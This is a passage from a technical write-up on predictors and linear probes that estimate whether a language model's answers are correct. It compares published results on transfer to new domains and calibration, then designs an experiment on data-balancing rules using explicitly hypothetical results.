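| Several datasets with a different kind of task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset with a different kind of task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None: the probability the language model gave its own answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For this probe, training on several datasets worked better than training on one, whether that one had the same kind of task as the test data or a different kind. Extra data can't explain the advantage. But on Llama, a probe on attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on earlier words, did better after training on one dataset with the same kind of task (PRR 0.24) than on several datasets (0.17).

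The last row shows a harder baseline, the language model's own answer probability, which needs no training and beat this probe in every unfamiliar setting. Only one of the eleven trained methods in the comparison beat the answer probability on an unfamiliar short-answer dataset, by 0.59 to 0.57 on Llama, and that method used the answer probability as one of its inputs. A balancing rule could therefore beat plain pooling and still produce a predictor that isn't worth using.

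Results were much weaker for long answers. When Stacey and colleagues graded Llama's answers with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, the probe's PRR fell from 0.32 with the test dataset's own training data to 0.03 with several other datasets. When they used a language-model judge instead, the same probe's PRR fell from 0.33 to 0.14. The measured drop in a new domain therefore depends partly on how the answers are graded.

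In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on text that differed more from the training data. They pooled about 1,000 questions from each of seven short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice benchmarks and trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was correct. They then had the same language models write freely about people, books, cities and other subjects, split the texts into single factual claims, and tested the probes on those claims.

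The pooled probes performed roughly as well as methods that need no training, and neither was consistently better. On Qwen-3-8B, some pooled probes were among the strongest methods when averaged over eight domains. On Gemma and Llama, methods without training often did as well or better, and some probes scored close to chance in some domains.

Srey and colleagues also trained probes on 256 graded claims from biographies. On Qwen, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64 in the other eight domains, depending on the input. The entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which requires no training, reached 0.68. Training on a few hundred graded claims from one domain therefore did not guarantee good ranking in another.

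### Probabilities in unfamiliar domains

Pooling domains changes how high a predictor's probabilities are as well as how they rank questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that the predictor trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident. The second predictor may have treated GSM8K like one of the tasks added to trivia and carried over that task's success rate, but the experiment doesn't test this.

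The trivia predictor failed in different ways on arithmetic and LAMBADA. On arithmetic it ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, so most of the error probably came from probabilities that were too high or too low overall. Prior correction or Platt scaling might have fixed much of that. On LAMBADA its AUROC was only 0.606, so raising its uniformly low scores would still have left a poor ranking.

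The fall in Brier score on GSM8K, from 0.200 to 0.121, is hard to interpret. Kadavath and colleagues warn that Brier scores on this task are somewhat misleading, because the model gets most of the questions wrong and the predictor gives them low scores. Always predicting the share of questions the model knows would give a Brier score of 0.121 if that share were 14%, and 0.16 if it were 20%. A predictor that scores 0.121 could therefore have no skill or a useful amount, depending on that share. AUROC doesn't have this problem, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 is the stronger result.

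Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show more directly how a base accuracy carries over. They trained linear probes on TriviaQA, on GSM8K, and on both together to predict the chance that a model answers a question correctly. They estimated this chance from 100 sampled answers. Their Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the estimated chance.

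The three language models tested answered 93% to 96% of GSM8K questions correctly on average, but only 2% to 4% of SimpleQA questions. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA. Always predicting the model's GSM8K accuracy of 96% would have given a score of about 0.85. The probe had apparently learned to predict a correct answer for nearly every question, and it kept doing so on SimpleQA.

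Adding TriviaQA to the training data reduced this score to 0.07, but most of the reduction could come from the average prediction moving closer to the model's actual accuracy. Always predicting a model's average accuracy on SimpleQA would give a Brier score of at most 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the model. The mixed probes scored 0.04 to 0.07, roughly twice as high for each model. A builder could have done better on SimpleQA by grading about 100 answers and predicting their average accuracy for every question.

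The next table shows Brier scores averaged over the five datasets that none of these probes was trained on: SimpleQA, MATH, AIME, MMLU and GPQA.

| Language model | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.114 | 0.219 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.111 | 0.203 | 0.121 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.105 | 0.277 | 0.090 |

Mixing had the lowest average for two of the three models. Over the 15 combinations of model and unfamiliar dataset, the mixed probe was the best of the three probes in eight and the worst in five. It was the best for all three models on AIME but for none of them on MATH, although both datasets contain competition mathematics. On the two training datasets, mixing did little harm, and for gpt-oss-20b it improved both scores.

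A probe trained on this mixture can use a strong shortcut, telling the two datasets apart. Base accuracy was 49% to 65% on TriviaQA and at least 93% on GSM8K, so a baseline that used only the domain would have a pooled AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77. Yang and colleagues do not report how well the mixed probe ranks questions within a dataset, so its Brier scores do not show whether it learned much beyond that shortcut.

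### Balancing in the four studies

All four studies score each test task or domain separately, and some then average the results. None of the figures above is a pooled AUROC, so a predictor could not raise them just by telling the test domains apart. That is an advantage over results that pool several unseen benchmarks, such as those of Hayes and colleagues. But none of the four studies compares different balancing rules, so they can't show which works best.

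| Study | Composition of the training data | Measure on each test task or domain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Four tasks, with no label balancing described | AUROC and Brier score | Whether balancing would raise AUROC on GSM8K above 0.752 |
| Yang and colleagues | 7,473 training questions in each of two datasets, with no label balancing described | Brier score | Whether mixing or balancing improves ranking |
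| Stacey and colleagues | 1,800 examples in total, with a continuous quality score as the target | PRR | Whether balancing would recover any of the loss in a new domain |
| Srey and colleagues | About 1,000 questions from each of seven benchmarks, in their original label mix | AUROC | Whether label balancing would help the pooled probes |

Two of these designs make the domains about equal in size. Srey and colleagues also stratified their split by correctness, which gives the training and test sets the same share of correct answers but doesn't remove the link between domain and label.

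Stacey and colleagues use a continuous quality score as the target. Label balancing needs two classes, so applying it to these scores would require choosing a cut-off first. Subtracting each domain's average score from its targets would be a closer equivalent, although none of these studies tests it.

### Six arms trained on the same rows

To settle the matter, an experiment has to change the balancing rule and keep everything else the same. It needs six arms, all described in earlier sections:

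- the raw pool, with every weight at 1
- equal total weight for every domain
- global label balancing
- per-domain label balancing
- ordinary weights with a separate intercept for each domain
- training on pairs of correct and incorrect cases from the same domain

Every arm should use the same graded answers, which is easy if the rules change only the weights or the loss. Discarding answers would confuse the effect of balance with the effect of having less data. For example, with seven domains of 1,000 answers each and base accuracies of 30%, 40% and so on up to 90%, discarding answers until each domain has as many correct as incorrect ones would leave 4,400 of the 7,000. A builder who prefers discarding should randomly cut each of the other arms to 4,400 answers. All arms should also train for the same number of steps, and the weights in each weighted arm should average 1 so that a rule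 doesn't change the size of the training steps.

The choice of input also affects how well the predictor transfers to new tasks. Stacey and colleagues found that probes on the middle and last layers had similar PRRs on familiar data (0.58 and 0.52), but PRRs of 0.25 and −0.05 when trained on a different kind of task. These figures are averages over two language models and three datasets. Srey and colleagues found an even larger effect in Qwen-3-8B when they trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on another.

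| Input to the probe | AUROC, same answer format | AUROC, different answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the question | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states averaged over layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Differences between layers, combined with entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

If the builder chose the input separately for each arm, such differences could easily hide the effect of balancing. The builder should use the same input for all six arms, then repeat the experiment with another input to see whether the ranking of the arms changes.

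Each arm may still need its own penalty on large coefficients, because giving rare answers large weights makes overfitting more likely. The builder should try the same list of penalty settings for every arm and choose by within-domain AUROC on validation questions from the training domains. If the builder chose settings using the held-out domain, results there would no longer measure performance on an unseen domain.

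### Folds, seeds and resampled questions

With the arms fixed, the experiment proceeds as follows:

1. Train each arm on all seven domains and test it on new questions from them. This gives pooled and within-domain AUROC for familiar domains.
2. Leave out one domain at a time, along with any close relatives, and train each arm again on the rest. Compute AUROC in the domain left out.
3. Repeat every run with five random seeds.
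4. In each held-out domain, set aside 100 graded answers for correcting the probabilities. Measure ECE on the others, before and after the correction.
5. Score the same test cases with the domain-only baseline and, for an answer-level predictor, with the language model's own answer probability.

With six arms and five seeds, training once on all the domains and seven times with one domain left out produces 240 predictors. That is practical for linear probes, since the builder can compute the hidden states once and save them. Labels for a question-only predictor can also require few sampled answers. When Yang and colleagues trained probes on success rates from ten sampled answers per question instead of 100, Brier scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K hardly changed for most models, and the score for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA improved. For a fine-tuned language model, 240 runs may be too many. The builder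 could then drop global balancing, which has the weakest theoretical case, and use fewer folds.

Results vary more between seeds on held-out domains than on familiar data. Stacey and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on a different kind of task and tested it on SciQ. The run in their main results had a PRR of −0.33, but the average over five seeds was −0.02. For the middle-layer probe trained on several other datasets, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.07 on SciQ alone and 0.03 for the average over three datasets. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the difference between two arms run once each has a standard deviation of about 0.04, which falls to about 0.02 with five seeds per arm.

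The builder should compute AUROC separately for each held-out domain and then average the results. Pooling the scores from all seven folds into one AUROC would compare outputs of seven different predictors, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

To estimate uncertainty, the builder resamples whole questions and calculates the difference between two arms on the same draw. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives an interval for the difference. Because both arms are scored on the same questions, a draw with many hard-to-rank questions lowers both scores, and much of that noise cancels in the difference.

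A rough calculation shows how small a difference between arms the experiment could detect. With 500 single-answer test questions in each of the seven domains, one arm's average AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.012 from chance alone. If the noise in two arms has a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.007 and a 95% interval of about ±0.014. Variation between seeds widens this interval.

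Results on a single domain are much less reliable when one label is scarce. When Srey and colleagues tested 637 of Gemma's claims about books, about 95% were correct, so only about 29 were incorrect. By the formula given earlier, an AUROC of 0.60 on this set would be less than two standard deviations above chance. The real uncertainty is larger because several claims came from the same text. A held-out domain with at least 100 cases of each label is a safer choice.

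These intervals describe uncertainty about questions in the seven chosen domains, not about how the arms would perform in an eighth. To judge that, the builder should also count the domains in which one arm beats another. If two arms were equally good, a given arm would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning in all seven domains and about a 23% chance of winning in at least five. These odds are only a guide because the folds share most of their training data.

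A fair comparison of calibration corrects every arm in the same way, by fitting one constant to the 100 set-aside answers. Correcting only the balanced arms would give them an unfair advantage, because the raw pool's probabilities can also be wrong in a new domain. For per-domain balancing, comparing this constant with plain prior correction also shows whether the new domain has shifted the scores for reasons other than its correct-answer rate.

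Before the correction, the intercept arm can use the average of its training intercepts. The pair-trained arm has an ECE only after the correction, because its scores are not probabilities.

### Choosing a winner from constructed results

The following results are hypothetical. They assume a test set of seven equal-sized domains with the base accuracies used above, which range from 30% to 90%. The pooled figures follow from the within-domain figures if log-odds scores have bell-shaped distributions and predictors use the base accuracies fully without balancing and not at all after it. The held-out figures are invented to illustrate the decision.

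| Arm | Pooled AUROC | Within-domain AUROC | Pooled AUROC with base accuracies added back | Held-out AUROC | Held-out ECE, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-only baseline | 0.738 | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.04 |
| Raw pool | 0.778 | 0.660 | 0.778 | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.06 |
| Equal domain sizes | 0.782 | 0.670 | 0.782 | 0.61 | 0.20, 0.06 |
| Global label balancing | 0.778 | 0.660 | 0.778 | 0.60 | 0.21, 0.06 |
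| Per-domain label balancing | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.797 | 0.65 | 0.19, 0.05 |
| Domain intercepts, dropped after training | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.795 | 0.64 | 0.18, 0.05 |
| Pairs within domains | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.792 | 0.64 | none, 0.05 |

Equal domain sizes give the highest pooled AUROC, 0.782, while per-domain balancing scores below even the domain-only baseline. Per-domain balancing gives the highest within-domain AUROC, 0.700. The rankings differ because only about 12% of the correct–incorrect pairs in pooled AUROC lie within a domain. On the other 88%, which pair answers from different domains, AUROC is about 0.80 with equal domain sizes and 0.70 with per-domain balancing.

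That lead on pairs from different domains comes from base accuracy, which the builder already knows for familiar domains. Adding each domain's base accuracy back to the balanced scores raises their pooled AUROC from 0.700 to 0.797. Per-domain balancing therefore does better in a fair comparison on familiar domains, with 0.797 against 0.782.

Based on these results, the review service that gets questions from known domains should use the balanced predictor with base accuracies added back. The history tutor should use it too, because the tutor only makes comparisons within one domain. For a new domain, the relevant results are in the held-out column, where per-domain balancing beats the raw pool by 0.05, several times the standard error of about 0.007.

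The held-out AUROCs of the last three arms differ by only 0.01, less than the experiment could reliably detect, so the builder can choose among them on practical grounds. Domain intercepts avoid large weights and give probabilities directly in familiar domains. Pair training suits a system that only needs a ranking, and per-domain weights are the easiest to add to existing training code.

ECE would be a poor way to choose between the arms, and is useful here only for checking that the correction worked. Before correction, the arms have almost equally poor ECE, because none of them has information about the held-out domain's base accuracy. After correction, the domain-only baseline has the lowest ECE.

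Suppose the pooled AUROC of per-domain balancing reached only 0.765 after the builder added base accuracies back, while its within-domain and held-out figures stayed the same. This could happen if balancing left domain-wide shifts in the scores that were unrelated to base accuracy. The review service should then use equal domain sizes, but the tutor should still use per-domain balancing.

If no arm beats the raw pool by more than about 0.014 in held-out AUROC, the builder should keep the raw pool. The builder should choose this margin and the deciding measure before running the experiment, because comparing six arms on several measures makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance.
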